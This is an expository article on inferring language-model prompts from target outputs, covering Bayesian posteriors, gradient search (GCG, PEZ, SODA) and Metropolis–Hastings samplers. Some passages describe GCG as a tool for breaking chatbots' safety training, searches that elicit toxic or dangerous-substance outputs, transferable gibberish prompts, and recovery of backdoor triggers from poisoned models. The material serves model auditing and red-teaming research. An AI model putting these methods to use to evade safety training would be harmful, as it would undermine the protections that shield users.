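# Inferring prompts from outputs by Bayesian posterior sampling

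## What it means to infer a prompt from an output

A language model is a computer program that takes some text, called the prompt, and continues it with more text, called the output. Prompt inference starts from an output and looks for prompts that would have led the model to produce it. Companies that test chatbots often know what they do not want a model to write, and want to know what a user would have to type to get it. Other researchers start from the correct answers to a task and look for an instruction that reliably gets the model to produce them.

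Researchers pose the problem in two ways. Some search for the single prompt that makes the output most probable. Others take a Bayesian approach, starting with a probability distribution over plausible prompts, updating it based on the output, and drawing samples from the result. Both approaches require the probability of a piece of text, which language models compute as part of their normal operation.

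### Tokens and the chain rule

Models read and write text in tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) defines tokens as units that may be characters, pieces of words or whole words, as the model's builder chooses. Large models mostly use pieces of words, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more.

Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. To write a reply, software picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same numbers also yield the probability of a text that somebody else wrote. The chain rule of probability is the recipe: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For a three-word text,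 counting each word as one token,

p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat) × p(stop | the cat sat),

where the vertical bar reads "given". The last factor is the probability that the text ends there, which models express through a special end-of-sequence token. If the four factors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.001 (invented values), the text would have probability 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Products like this shrink quickly as prompts get longer. An ordinary ten-token question whose tokens each have a probability of about one in sixteen has a total probability near 10⁻¹². Researchers therefore usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. They call a prompt's log-probability under a language model its fluency, and use it as a rough measure of how natural the prompt is.

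### Many prompts for one output

The target y is the output whose possible prompts we want to find, and x is a prompt. The probability that the model produces y when given x is p(y|x), which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Almost any target has many prompts that could produce it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the target "over the lazy dog". A prompt can ask the model to repeat the phrase, or it can start the sentence about the quick brown fox and let the model finish it. Strictly speaking, every prompt is a candidate, because the final step of a standard model gives each token a probability above zero. Good candidates differ from bad ones only in their elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with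 elicitation probabilities below 0.01 but above zero, which a tester who samples one reply per prompt will usually fail to distinguish from zero.

One prompt can also lead to different outputs on different runs, because the model picks tokens at random. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, therefore describe the mapping between prompts and outputs as many-to-many. The ambiguity comes from seeing only the text. Inside the network, each token position has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions that OpenAI's older GPT-2 model meets, each set of hidden states comes from exactly one input. The output text alone does not identify its prompt in this way.

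Inferring prompts from an output has no single right answer, and a prompt can be a good candidate even if nobody ever typed it. Recovering the hidden prompt that somebody actually used is a separate problem. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) worked on that problem and recovered 27% of prompts word for word from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

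### Bayes' rule for prompts

Suppose prompts arrive at random, prompt x with probability p(x), and the model then answers. The chance that x arrives and the model answers y is p(x) × p(y|x). It is also the chance of y, by whatever route, times the chance that x was the prompt given that y came out: p(y) × p(x|y). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by p(y) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x) / p(y).

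The left side is the posterior, the probability of each prompt given the target. The right side contains the prior p(x), which is how plausible each prompt is before we see the target, and the elicitation probability p(y|x), also called the likelihood. The denominator p(y), the normalizer, is the sum of p(x) × p(y|x) over all prompts, which is the average rate at which prompts from the prior produce the target.

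Computing the numerator for any one prompt takes little compute. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, outputs next-token probabilities for every position of a text in one run. If one model supplies both factors and the target directly follows the prompt, a single pass over both gives every probability in the product. Using a separate model for the prior requires a second pass. In *BayesPO*, Zhou and Ou (2026) look for an instruction that explains several input–output pairs at once, so they multiply the prior by one elicitation probability for each pair. This takes correspondingly more compute, but the total is still small.

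The normalizer, by contrast, can't be computed exactly, because it is a sum over every possible prompt. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens, and as Zhou and Ou note, the number grows exponentially with length. Estimating the sum from random prompts also fails when the target is rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that if an event has a probability well below 1/n, then n random draws will almost always contain no instance of it, so the estimate will be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To get reliable reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, Wu and Hilton had to run small models on about four billion random inputs for each kind of input they studied.

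Much of the work doesn't require p(y). Because p(y) is the same for every prompt, it cancels in the ratio of two prompts' posterior probabilities, which depends only on the two numerators. Samplers such as Metropolis–Hastings rely on this.

Rejection sampling is also a simple way to draw exact posterior samples. It draws a prompt from the prior, samples the model's response, keeps the prompt if the response is the target, and otherwise discards it and tries again. This takes 1/p(y) draws on average for each prompt kept. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a related problem, sampling a model's responses to a fixed prompt on condition that they show some unwanted behaviour. It generated 50 million responses for each of 20 prompts so that a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁵ would still appear about 500 times. This was feasible because the model was tiny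 and the responses were at most 50 tokens long.

### Exact strings and judged behaviours

So far the target has been an exact string, which is convenient because one pass gives its elicitation probability. Testers often care about something broader. Instructions for making chlorine gas can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of one wording may be a poor guide to how often the model gives useful instructions. Jones and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, though for most purposes they used a fixed sentence, or a key word within it, because that took much less computation.

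The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a sampled output shows it, whatever the wording. Bayes' rule still applies, with the class of such outputs in place of y. Estimating the probability takes more work, because someone has to sample many outputs for each prompt and decide which ones count. A text pattern is enough for simple behaviours, and Xun and colleagues use patterns that detect profanity or Chinese characters. For other behaviours, researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. Li and colleagues give the judge a question and the answer they want the output to support, such as why veins look blue and "due to deoxygenated blood", and use the judge's probability for that answer as the score. They score only the response the prompted model gives when it picks the most probable token at every step, which avoids sampling many outputs but doesn't average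 over the possible outputs.

The judge's errors become part of the target. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful model behaviour, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had a judge follow a list of yes/no questions. They report that automated search tends to find the gaps in such lists, especially when the behaviour is hard to bring about. Their early self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match. A sampler aimed at the posterior under that judge could have worked perfectly and still returned prompts about sprained ankles. They repaired the lists over several rounds in which people checked what the search had found.

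### Choosing the prior

Bayes' rule does not specify the prior p(x), and the choice of prior changes the answer. The easiest option is to reuse a language model. Li and colleagues use the model under study, while Zhou and Ou allow either that model or a different one. A base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, gives a broad prior that favors fluent text over gibberish. But most fluent text was never meant for a chatbot, so a base model may well assign a higher probability to a headline or the first line of a recipe than to a request for help. Further training narrows the prior. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trained a small Llama model on question–answer pairs before using it, so their prior in effect covers short factual questions.

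Finding out what users would type requires a distribution over user messages. Jones and colleagues assume an abstract one, the distribution of queries a model receives once it is in public use. In practice the nearest thing is a user simulator, a model that imitates the human side of a chat. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares several, including UserLM-8B, SFTUser-14B and USP. The first two were trained on WildChat, a collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations, and USP was trained on about 95,000 conversations from the LMSYS-Chat logs. A simulator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to any message and can serve as a prior. Xun and colleagues note that if a simulator's prompts are paired with the target model's responses, the posterior samples show which prompts trigger the behaviour.

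The prior need not describe typical users. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues built a prior over attackers by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries per instruction, each an attempt to extract directions for making a dangerous substance.

Some priors go to the other extreme and have no grammar at all. Wu and Hilton fix a length and draw each token independently, for instance from hexadecimal characters or English words. Such a prior is easy to state exactly and to compute, which suited their purpose of measuring small probabilities, but it doesn't help find readable prompts. Under any prior, prompts given too little probability will almost never appear among the samples, however well they work.

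### Where a prompt ends

A prior over prompts of varying length has to include the probability that the prompt stops where it does. Nando Tezoh and colleagues leave this factor out of the prior they write down, which is a product over the prompt's tokens, although their sampler inserts and deletes tokens and so compares prompts of different lengths.

Without a stop symbol, the next-token probabilities sum to one over ordinary tokens, so the prompts of each length have a total probability of one, and the prior summed over all lengths is infinite. The normalizer is finite only if the average elicitation probability falls quickly enough as prompts grow longer. For an everyday target, it is hard to see why that probability should fall to zero, since a long text can lead up to a short remark about as easily as a short text can. If the normalizer is infinite, there is no posterior to sample from.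 Even if a limit on length keeps it finite, a question that breaks off in the middle never has a lower prior than the complete question, because each further token can't raise the product.

The fix is to multiply the prompt's probability by the probability of stopping after it, which for a chat model is the probability of the marker that closes the user's turn. Fixing the length in advance, as Zhou and Ou do, also works, because the probabilities of all prompts of that length sum to one. The stop factor can fail in principle, because some models give probability to texts that never end. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues build a toy model with two letters, a and b, in which a text that has used b can never stop. Its finite strings have a total probability of only one third. They warn that Markov chain samplers on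 such models will not converge to the correct distribution. They also prove that transformers give no probability to endless texts, so the stop factor is enough for the models that matter here.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the target is the reply "Take an umbrella." and only 1,003 prompts have any real chance of producing it. One is a gibberish string, which researchers call a pseudoprompt, that produces the target almost every time. One tells the model to repeat the sentence. One is an apt question, "It looks like rain. What should I take with me?" The other thousand are ordinary questions about weather, packing and trips to Scotland, each of which produces this exact reply one time in twenty.

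| Prompt | Prior | Elicitation probability | Prior × elicitation probability | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish string | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻³¹ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| "Repeat this" prompt | 10⁻¹³ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 11% |
| Apt question | 10⁻¹² | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 34% |
| A thousand ordinary questions | 10⁻¹⁴ each | 0.05 each | 5 × 10⁻¹³ together | 56% together |

The maximum-likelihood prompt, the one with the highest elicitation probability regardless of its prior, is the gibberish string. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) prompt, the single most probable prompt under the posterior, is the apt question. One sample from the posterior will be an ordinary question about 56% of the time, the apt question about 34% of the time and the copying prompt about 11% of the time. In practice, the gibberish never appears.

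The apt question is 600 times as probable as any single ordinary question, but a sample is still more likely than not to be an ordinary one because there are so many of them. An optimizer that adds the log-prior to its objective, as in one of the two objectives that Nando Tezoh and colleagues compare, moves toward the apt question and gives no information about the many ordinary ones. The copying prompt belongs in the posterior with a modest share, but it scores so well on elicitation that training methods can collapse onto it.

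The fourth column sums to about 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is the normalizer. Rejection sampling would therefore need more than a trillion prompts from the prior for each one it accepted, even though the problem has a thousand sensible answers.

### Tempered posteriors

Many methods aim at a distribution slightly different from the posterior, one proportional to

p(x)ᵃ × p(y|x)ᵇ,

where the exponents a and b set how much weight the prior and the elicitation probability get. This is a tempered posterior, and a = b = 1 gives back the ordinary one. The reasons for tempering vary. Zhou and Ou run several Markov chains side by side and raise both factors to the power 1/T, with a different temperature T for each chain. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so that a chain can wander between regions that would otherwise trap it, while the chain at T = 1 still aims at the true posterior. Wu and Hilton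 leave the prior alone and multiply it by an exponential of the model's raw score for the target token divided by T. They call the result a Boltzmann posterior, and use it to look where the rare output is more common. Li and colleagues train a model on an objective with two adjustable weights, one on the diversity of its prompts and one on their fluency. With both weights at 1, the ideal solution is the exact posterior; other settings temper it, and setting both to one half, for example, works out to a = 1 and b = 2.

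In the umbrella example, that last setting raises the copying prompt from 11% to 44% of the samples, level with the apt question, and leaves 12% for the thousand ordinary questions combined. Raising the temperature to T = 2 on both factors does the reverse, and ordinary questions then make up 96%. Readers therefore need to know the exponents to interpret the proportions in any set of sampled prompts. As b grows with the prior held fixed, the distribution concentrates on the maximum-likelihood prompt. Here that is the gibberish string, but its prior is seventeen orders of magnitude lower than the copying prompt's, so it overtakes the copying prompt only when b reaches about 950.

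## The case for searching for the single best prompt

Suppose a company wants to know whether any prompt will get its chatbot to produce a certain sentence. One working prompt shows that the answer is yes, however unusual it is and however many others exist. The tester can easily check it by running it and reading the reply. That test doesn't work for a set of posterior samples, because it can't show whether they were drawn in the right proportions. But a failed search leaves the question open, because it covers only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

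Searching also works well for rare targets. Rejection sampling almost always fails on them, and a failed attempt gives no information about where to look next. Someone who computes the elicitation probability can see that a change of wording raised it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ and keep the change.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, used a search of this kind on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and found hundreds of prompts that led it to make toxic statements about celebrities. One reason they give for maximizing instead of sampling is that software often runs a model with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and can make a fairly improbable output certain. If each token of a twenty-token target has probability 0.8, the whole target has an elicitation probability of only about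 0.01, yet greedy decoding produces it every time. Whenever p(y|x) is above one half, so is the probability of every token in the target, and greedy decoding is sure to produce it.

Some problems have one right answer. For example, a tampered model may contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes it misbehave, and an investigator wants to find that phrase. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered six such phrases from one poisoned model in fewer than 1,000 steps of their search algorithm, SODA.

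### The objective and the gradient

The basic objective is to find the maximum-likelihood prompt, the x that maximizes log p(y|x), usually among prompts of a fixed length. The regularized version maximizes log p(y|x) + log p(x), which gives the MAP prompt.

Prompts are made of separate tokens, so a search can't improve a prompt through small continuous changes. It could instead try every single-token replacement, but for a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 that takes 320,000 runs of the model per step. Gradients reduce the number of runs. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and one backward pass computes how the objective would respond to small changes in every embedding. The search can use this to estimate the effect of all 320,000 replacements at once. The estimates are rough because replacing a token usually changes its embedding a lot,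 and the gradient only describes small changes.

### Three ways to search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to break chatbots' safety training, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It builds on HotFlip (2018) and AutoPrompt (2020), which also used gradients to guide token swaps. At each step, the variant in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) finds the 256 most promising tokens for every position and draws 256 candidate replacements from these lists. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so a bad gradient estimate wastes a trial but does not by itself decide which token goes in.

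*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, called PEZ, which *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes as a version of projected gradient descent. PEZ keeps one continuous vector for each prompt position. At each step it rounds the vectors to the nearest real token embeddings, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt, and applies the update to the unrounded vectors. Small updates accumulate until a vector rounds to a different token. Wen and colleagues mainly used PEZ to find captions for images. Their eight-token prompts produced pictures almost as similar to the originals as those from a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of stock phrases (0.697 against 0.707 on one set of web images, by an automatic similarity score).

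The newest of the three, *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026), replaces single tokens with weighted mixtures of tokens during the search. It gives each prompt position a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and feeds the model the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Random noise added to the scores imitates drawing one token at each position, and a temperature controls how close the mixture comes to a single token. Because every operation is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the scores, along with a separate temperature for each position. GBDA, a 2021 method with much the same design, fixes the temperature in advance, and in the 2026 paper's tests it did barely better than a crude baseline.

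They tested two open models on 20-token targets, ranging from very predictable text to text the model would hardly ever write. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, the outputs matched the targets perfectly or nearly so, depending on the model. Shorter prompts were harder. With ten tokens, the three-billion-parameter model reproduced 24 of 25 targets exactly under greedy decoding, but the 135-million-parameter model reproduced only 2. The gap between the models is large, though 25 targets is a small test. Prompts and targets shared well under 20% of their tokens, so the method didn't succeed by telling the model to repeat the target.

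### What the searches return

The prompts from these searches are usually pseudoprompts. The ten-token prompts that worked so well on Denamganaï and Subr's larger model had perplexities between 1.7 million and 31 million. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 150,000, less than a tenth of the lowest value for these prompts.

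Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) made the best-known study of such strings, *Prompts have evil twins*. They took 100 ordinary instructions and had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 replies to each. They then used GCG to search for a prompt that made all 100 replies as probable as possible. This maximum-likelihood search amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of replies to the two prompts, a measure of how much they differ that is zero when they are identical. For comparison, they showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the instruction.

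For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. GCG returned a garbled string containing "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, its result was closer to the original than the guess was for 92 of the 100 instructions. GCG did about as well as GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens.

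The strings also work on models that played no part in the search. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of the 100 strings got a fully faithful answer from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B, the model they came from. All of these models are old now, but the result suggests that pseudoprompts are not just a quirk of one network.

Rakotonirina and colleagues studied how the strings work. They had Pythia-6.9B, another open model, continue Wikipedia passages, then used GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in the resulting 208 pairs of natural and machine-made prompts, and repeated the main experiments on five other models.

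In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of slots. The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. Of the tokens left after deletion, 76% had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Half had 15 substitutes or fewer, and those substitutes tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. A few replacements changed the output in a sensible way. For example, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one garbled string turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada".

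Natural prompts behaved similarly. On average, 61% of their tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation, although they were about four times as long as the pseudoprompts and so had more tokens to remove. Pseudoprompts may therefore work through the way models process all text, which would help explain why they transfer.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) extended the evil-twin search to 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. They also trained a small model whose tokens are whole words, so that the strings would contain no word fragments. The strings were still nonsense, and one begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". When they deleted one token at a time, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end, and nouns were the largest group overall. Natural prompts showed the same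 pattern.

The choice of words differed much more. The machine-made prompts relied on tokens that are rare in the training data, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, they scored 0.90 for the whole-word model, against 0.71 for the natural prompts. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a handful of the model's internal activations. The researchers suggest using such a classifier to flag suspicious prompts, which would make pseudoprompts less useful to an attacker.

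### Is the missing prior to blame?

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that the search returns gibberish because the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out a sensible answer. The objective, log p(y|x), ignores how likely people are to write x. There are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings, but only about 10¹² of them can be typical questions if each of those has a probability near 10⁻¹². If, to take an invented rate, one string in 10³⁰ elicited the target almost every time, there would be 10¹⁵ such strings, a thousand times the number of typical questions.

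This diagnosis fits short targets best. A two-word answer such as "Roger Federer" is compatible with a vast number of prompts, so the choice among them depends mostly on the prior. More output leaves fewer compatible prompts. In tests on a small model, Skapars and colleagues used SODA to recover random inputs of at most three tokens. It recovered 17% of them exactly from 100 tokens of output text. When given the model's full set of next-token scores at a single position, it recovered 99.9% without a prior.

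The evil twins don't fit well with the diagnosis that the objective is at fault. The original instruction has zero divergence from itself, so with enough sampled replies no prompt can score better, and it beat the search's result in almost every comparison. GCG returned gibberish because it got stuck before reaching the optimum. A prior might still have helped the search.

### The optimizer's remedies

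The direct reply to the Bayesian objection is to put the prior into the objective. In the umbrella example, going from the apt question to the gibberish string raises log p(y|x) by 1.2 but lowers log p(x) by 41, so the question scores much higher under the regularized objective. Researchers call the added term a fluency term or fluency penalty. They often give it a weight, which makes the result the peak of a tempered posterior.

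In practice the term has helped less than this arithmetic suggests. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues added one and got more fluent prompts with fewer strange tokens, but the search without it came closer to the original instruction 70% of the time. (Their printed formula has the sign of the term reversed, but the results fit the correct sign.) They also cut the vocabulary by about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in ordinary English, which got rid of many odd characters but made no significant difference to the match. Wen and colleagues gave fluency a weight of only 0.003, against 0.997 for the task, when they searched for prompts that make a model classify film reviews. Prompts found with the term did slightly better on other models, but within the margin of error, and many of the prompts from their experiments were still unreadable.

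Part of the difficulty is finding the prompt that the objective scores highest. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG with the full log-prior on 371 short answers, starting from random tokens, and for the tennis player's name it returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". Changing one token in a string like that makes it little more fluent while the neighbouring tokens are still nonsense, so reaching a readable prompt probably takes many steps that each improve the objective only slightly.

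This makes the starting point important. A warm start begins from a readable draft, which can come from a stronger chatbot, as in the evil-twin study, or from a reverse model, as Nando Tezoh and colleagues did. Their warm start increased the overlap in fluency between regularized GCG prompts and human questions from almost none to a substantial amount, but left the prompts with a lower elicitation probability than the human questions. GCG without the prior stayed far from fluent even with a readable start. By their measurements, the regularized, warm-started search comes close to their Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which is slightly ahead on both fluency and elicitation.

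Restarts help when a search gets stuck. SODA clears its optimizer's memory at regular intervals and, less often, replaces the current prompt with random values. Given several restarts and the model's next-token scores, it recovered natural inputs of up to 17 tokens exactly. On a three-billion-parameter model, a full search of 100,000 steps took about 25 minutes for one input, though a search stops early if it succeeds. Skapars and colleagues also tried a fluency penalty, which made very little difference to recovery. They note that it can move the optimum away from the true input.

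Restarting an optimizer also produces a list of prompts. The list can show that several prompts work, but how often each one appears depends on where the searches started and got stuck, so these frequencies are not posterior probabilities. Even the MAP prompt may be unlike most prompts that people would type.

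## Sampling by editing a draft prompt with Metropolis–Hastings and Langevin dynamics

Sampling gives a distribution over the prompts that lead to a target output, instead of a single prompt. From a set of samples, a tester can see what kinds of prompt lead to the target and roughly how common each kind is. The samplers in this section start a new run for each target, in which they edit a draft prompt many times.

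Rejection sampling takes too long for rare targets, and the posterior's normalizer is infeasible to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo needs neither rejection sampling nor the normalizer. It takes a random walk over prompts, called a Markov chain because each step depends only on the current prompt. With the right rule for the steps, the walk in the long run visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability.

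### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Metropolis and colleagues published the basic rule in 1953, and Hastings extended it in 1970. At each step the sampler makes a random change to the current prompt x, which gives a candidate x′. The proposal distribution q(x′|x) is the probability of getting x′ in this way from x. The sampler then computes the ratio

r = [p(x′) × p(y|x′) × q(x|x′)] / [p(x) × p(y|x) × q(x′|x)].

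If r is at least 1, the candidate replaces the current prompt. If r is below 1, it does so with probability r. If the candidate is rejected, the current prompt counts once more as a sample. The normalizer p(y) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of r.

If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the q factors cancel too. In the umbrella example, a move from an ordinary question to the apt question then has r = 600, so the sampler always accepts it. The opposite move has r = 1/600. In the long run, the chain spends 600 times as many steps on the apt question as on any single ordinary question, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

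The q factors correct for changes that are easier to make than to undo. To delete "please" from a prompt, the sampler only has to pick the right position, but to put it back, it has to pick both the right position and the right word from a vocabulary of many thousands. Without the correction, the chain would drift toward short prompts.

Suppose two prompts A and B have posterior probabilities π(A) and π(B), and r is below 1 for the move from A to B. If the chain already visits prompts in proportion to their posterior probabilities, it moves from A to B at the rate π(A) × q(B|A) × r. By the definition of r, this equals π(B) × q(A|B), which is the rate of moves from B to A, since the sampler accepts every proposed move in that direction. The rule works because these equal rates keep the proportions unchanged.

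If the chain can also get from any prompt to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, it converges to the posterior from any starting point, but the theorem gives no bound on how many steps this takes. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) defines the mixing time as the number of steps needed for the chain's distribution to come within a chosen distance of its target distribution, wherever the chain started. Practitioners usually discard the early steps, called the burn-in, because these still depend on the starting point.

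### Replacing, inserting and deleting words

The edit moves in prompt samplers come from *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which generates sentences that must contain certain keywords, such as an advertisement with "BMW" and "sports" in it. At each step the sampler picks a word at random and, with equal probability, replaces it, inserts a new word there or deletes it. Some earlier text samplers could only replace words, so they could not change a sentence's length. With insertion and deletion, the chain can get from any sentence to any other, in the worst case by deleting every word and inserting the new ones in order.

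Nando Tezoh and colleagues apply these moves to prompts in their BayesPrompt sampler. They start with two versions of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. The forward model processes questions and answers in the usual direction and provides the prior and the elicitation probability. The reverse model was trained on the same pairs with all tokens in reverse order, so given a reversed answer, it generates a question from the last token to the first. This question is the chain's first state.

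The sampler then picks a position uniformly at random and replaces, inserts or deletes tokens there with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It draws each new token from either the forward model, which predicts the token from the words to its left, or the reverse model, which predicts it from the answer and the words to its right. A replacement can change up to two tokens, while an insertion or deletion involves one. The sampler keeps only the final state of each chain.

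### Why the chain rejects almost every edit

The sampler accepts only about 2% of its proposals. Working out r for a replacement from the forward model shows why the rate is so low. Write the current prompt as u w v, where w is the token to replace, u is everything before it and v is everything after it. The candidate is u w′ v. By the chain rule, the prior of the current prompt is

p(x) = p(u) × p(w|u) × p(v|u w),

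and the prior of the candidate is the same with w′ in place of w. The probability of proposing w′ is p(w′|u) divided by the number of positions, and the probability of proposing the way back is p(w|u) divided by the same number. In r, p(u) cancels because it is in both priors. The factor p(w′|u) from the new prior cancels against the same factor in the proposal, and p(w|u) cancels likewise. What remains is

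r = [p(v|u w′) × p(y|x′)] / [p(v|u w) × p(y|x)].

So the prior terms up to and including the edited word cancel, and acceptance depends only on how likely the rest of the prompt and the target are with the new word, compared with the old one. Insertions and deletions give the same kind of ratio. To insert a token into a prompt of n tokens, the sampler picks one of n + 1 places, and to reverse the insertion it picks one of n + 1 tokens to delete, so those factors also cancel.

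However, the forward model proposes words based only on the preceding text. Suppose the prompt is "It looks like rain. What should I take with me?" and the sampler picks "rain" to replace. After "It looks like", a language model will mostly suggest words such as "you", "the" or "we". The rest of the prompt is much less probable after "It looks like you", and the edited prompt is less likely to elicit the target, "Take an umbrella." If, for illustration, the remaining words become a thousand times less probable and the target ten times less probable, the sampler accepts the change once in ten thousand tries. Changing two tokens at once will usually be harder still. Only the last word of the prompt avoids this problem, because v is empty there and r compares only elicitation probabilities, but the forward model still proposes that word without reference to the target.

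The end of the prompt is also where the missing stop factor matters. With it, r would include the probability that the prompt ends after its new last word, divided by the probability that it ends after the old one. BayesPrompt leaves this factor out, and one of the prompts that Nando Tezoh and colleagues print, "who has won the most state choppers controversies since 1996," ends in a comma.

Proposals from the reverse model have the opposite weakness, because they fit the answer and the words to the right but don't depend on the words to the left. If the forward and reverse models assigned the same joint probability to questions and answers, r would reduce to how well the earlier words fit. Two separately trained models won't match exactly, so the other factors in r cancel only partly. Nando Tezoh and colleagues found about the same acceptance rate with both kinds of proposal.

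Miao and colleagues avoided the problem for replacements by choosing each new word according to its probability given the words on both sides. This is a Gibbs step, a special case of Metropolis–Hastings in which r is always 1, so the sampler accepted all of its replacements, compared with 8–11% of its insertions and 3–5% of its deletions. A Gibbs step requires scoring the whole sentence once for every candidate word, so they first used a forward and a backward model to discard the unlikely ones. The 100% acceptance rate overstates how often replacements changed the sentence, because a Gibbs step can draw the word that was already there.

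### Have the chains converged?

Nando Tezoh and colleagues base their claim of convergence on a graph. For 371 answers, they ran one set of chains with forward proposals and another with reverse proposals, and plotted the average of −log[p(x)p(y|x)] at each step. The two curves settle in the same region, so the researchers conclude that the sampler is well mixed and that the choice of proposal hardly affects the result. They also take the low acceptance rate as a sign that the chains start in regions of high probability, where only small, precise changes are possible.

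The graph is weak evidence of mixing, since both sets of chains begin with drafts from the reverse model. A chain has mixed when its distribution no longer depends on where it began, and chains that begin in similar places can agree before they have mixed. A better test would start some chains from the reverse model and others from random text or unrelated questions, and check that they end up alike. Miao and colleagues tried something similar in their paraphrasing experiments. With 5% or 10% of the words in the starting sentence scrambled, the results were about as good as with an intact sentence. With all the words scrambled, the results improved slowly and were still unsatisfactory after 100 rounds, so the chains had not mixed by then. A chain with similar moves on prompts would probably also mix slowly.

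The plotted quantity, one number per prompt averaged over all 371 answers, is also too coarse to show whether a chain is stuck. In the umbrella example, each of the thousand ordinary questions has the same value of p(x)p(y|x), so a chain stuck on a question about packing would give the same curve as one that visited all thousand. A chain can easily get stuck, because turning one sensible question into another by editing one or two tokens at a time often produces broken sentences along the way. If every route includes a prompt a million times less probable than the current one, and proposals are about equally likely in both directions, the chain gets past that prompt about once in a million attempts.

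The low acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the chain is exploring the whole posterior or staying on one small peak. According to the formula for r, proposals that ignore half of the context are rejected frequently in both cases. At an acceptance rate of 2%, a thousand proposals produce about twenty changes.

If the sampler computes r correctly, no step can move the distribution of the chain's state further from the target distribution. Running the chain therefore can't make the set of prompts a worse approximation than the reverse model's drafts were, and it is legitimate to collect samples by starting many separate chains and keeping the final state of each. If the chains are short, though, the proportions among those samples will still depend heavily on the reverse model.

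### Using gradients to choose the edit

Proposals can take the target into account at little extra cost by using gradients, as the optimizers in the previous section do. Wu and Hilton adapted greedy coordinate gradient into a proposal for Metropolis–Hastings and called the method MHIS, for Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling. It aims at their Boltzmann posterior, p(x) × exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the model's raw score for the target token and T is a temperature. At each step the sampler picks a position at random and computes the gradient of the score there. This yields, for every token w in the vocabulary, an estimate g(w) of how much putting w in that position would raise the score. It then draws the new token with probability proportional to

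pᵢ(w) × exp(g(w)/T),

where pᵢ is the prior for position i.

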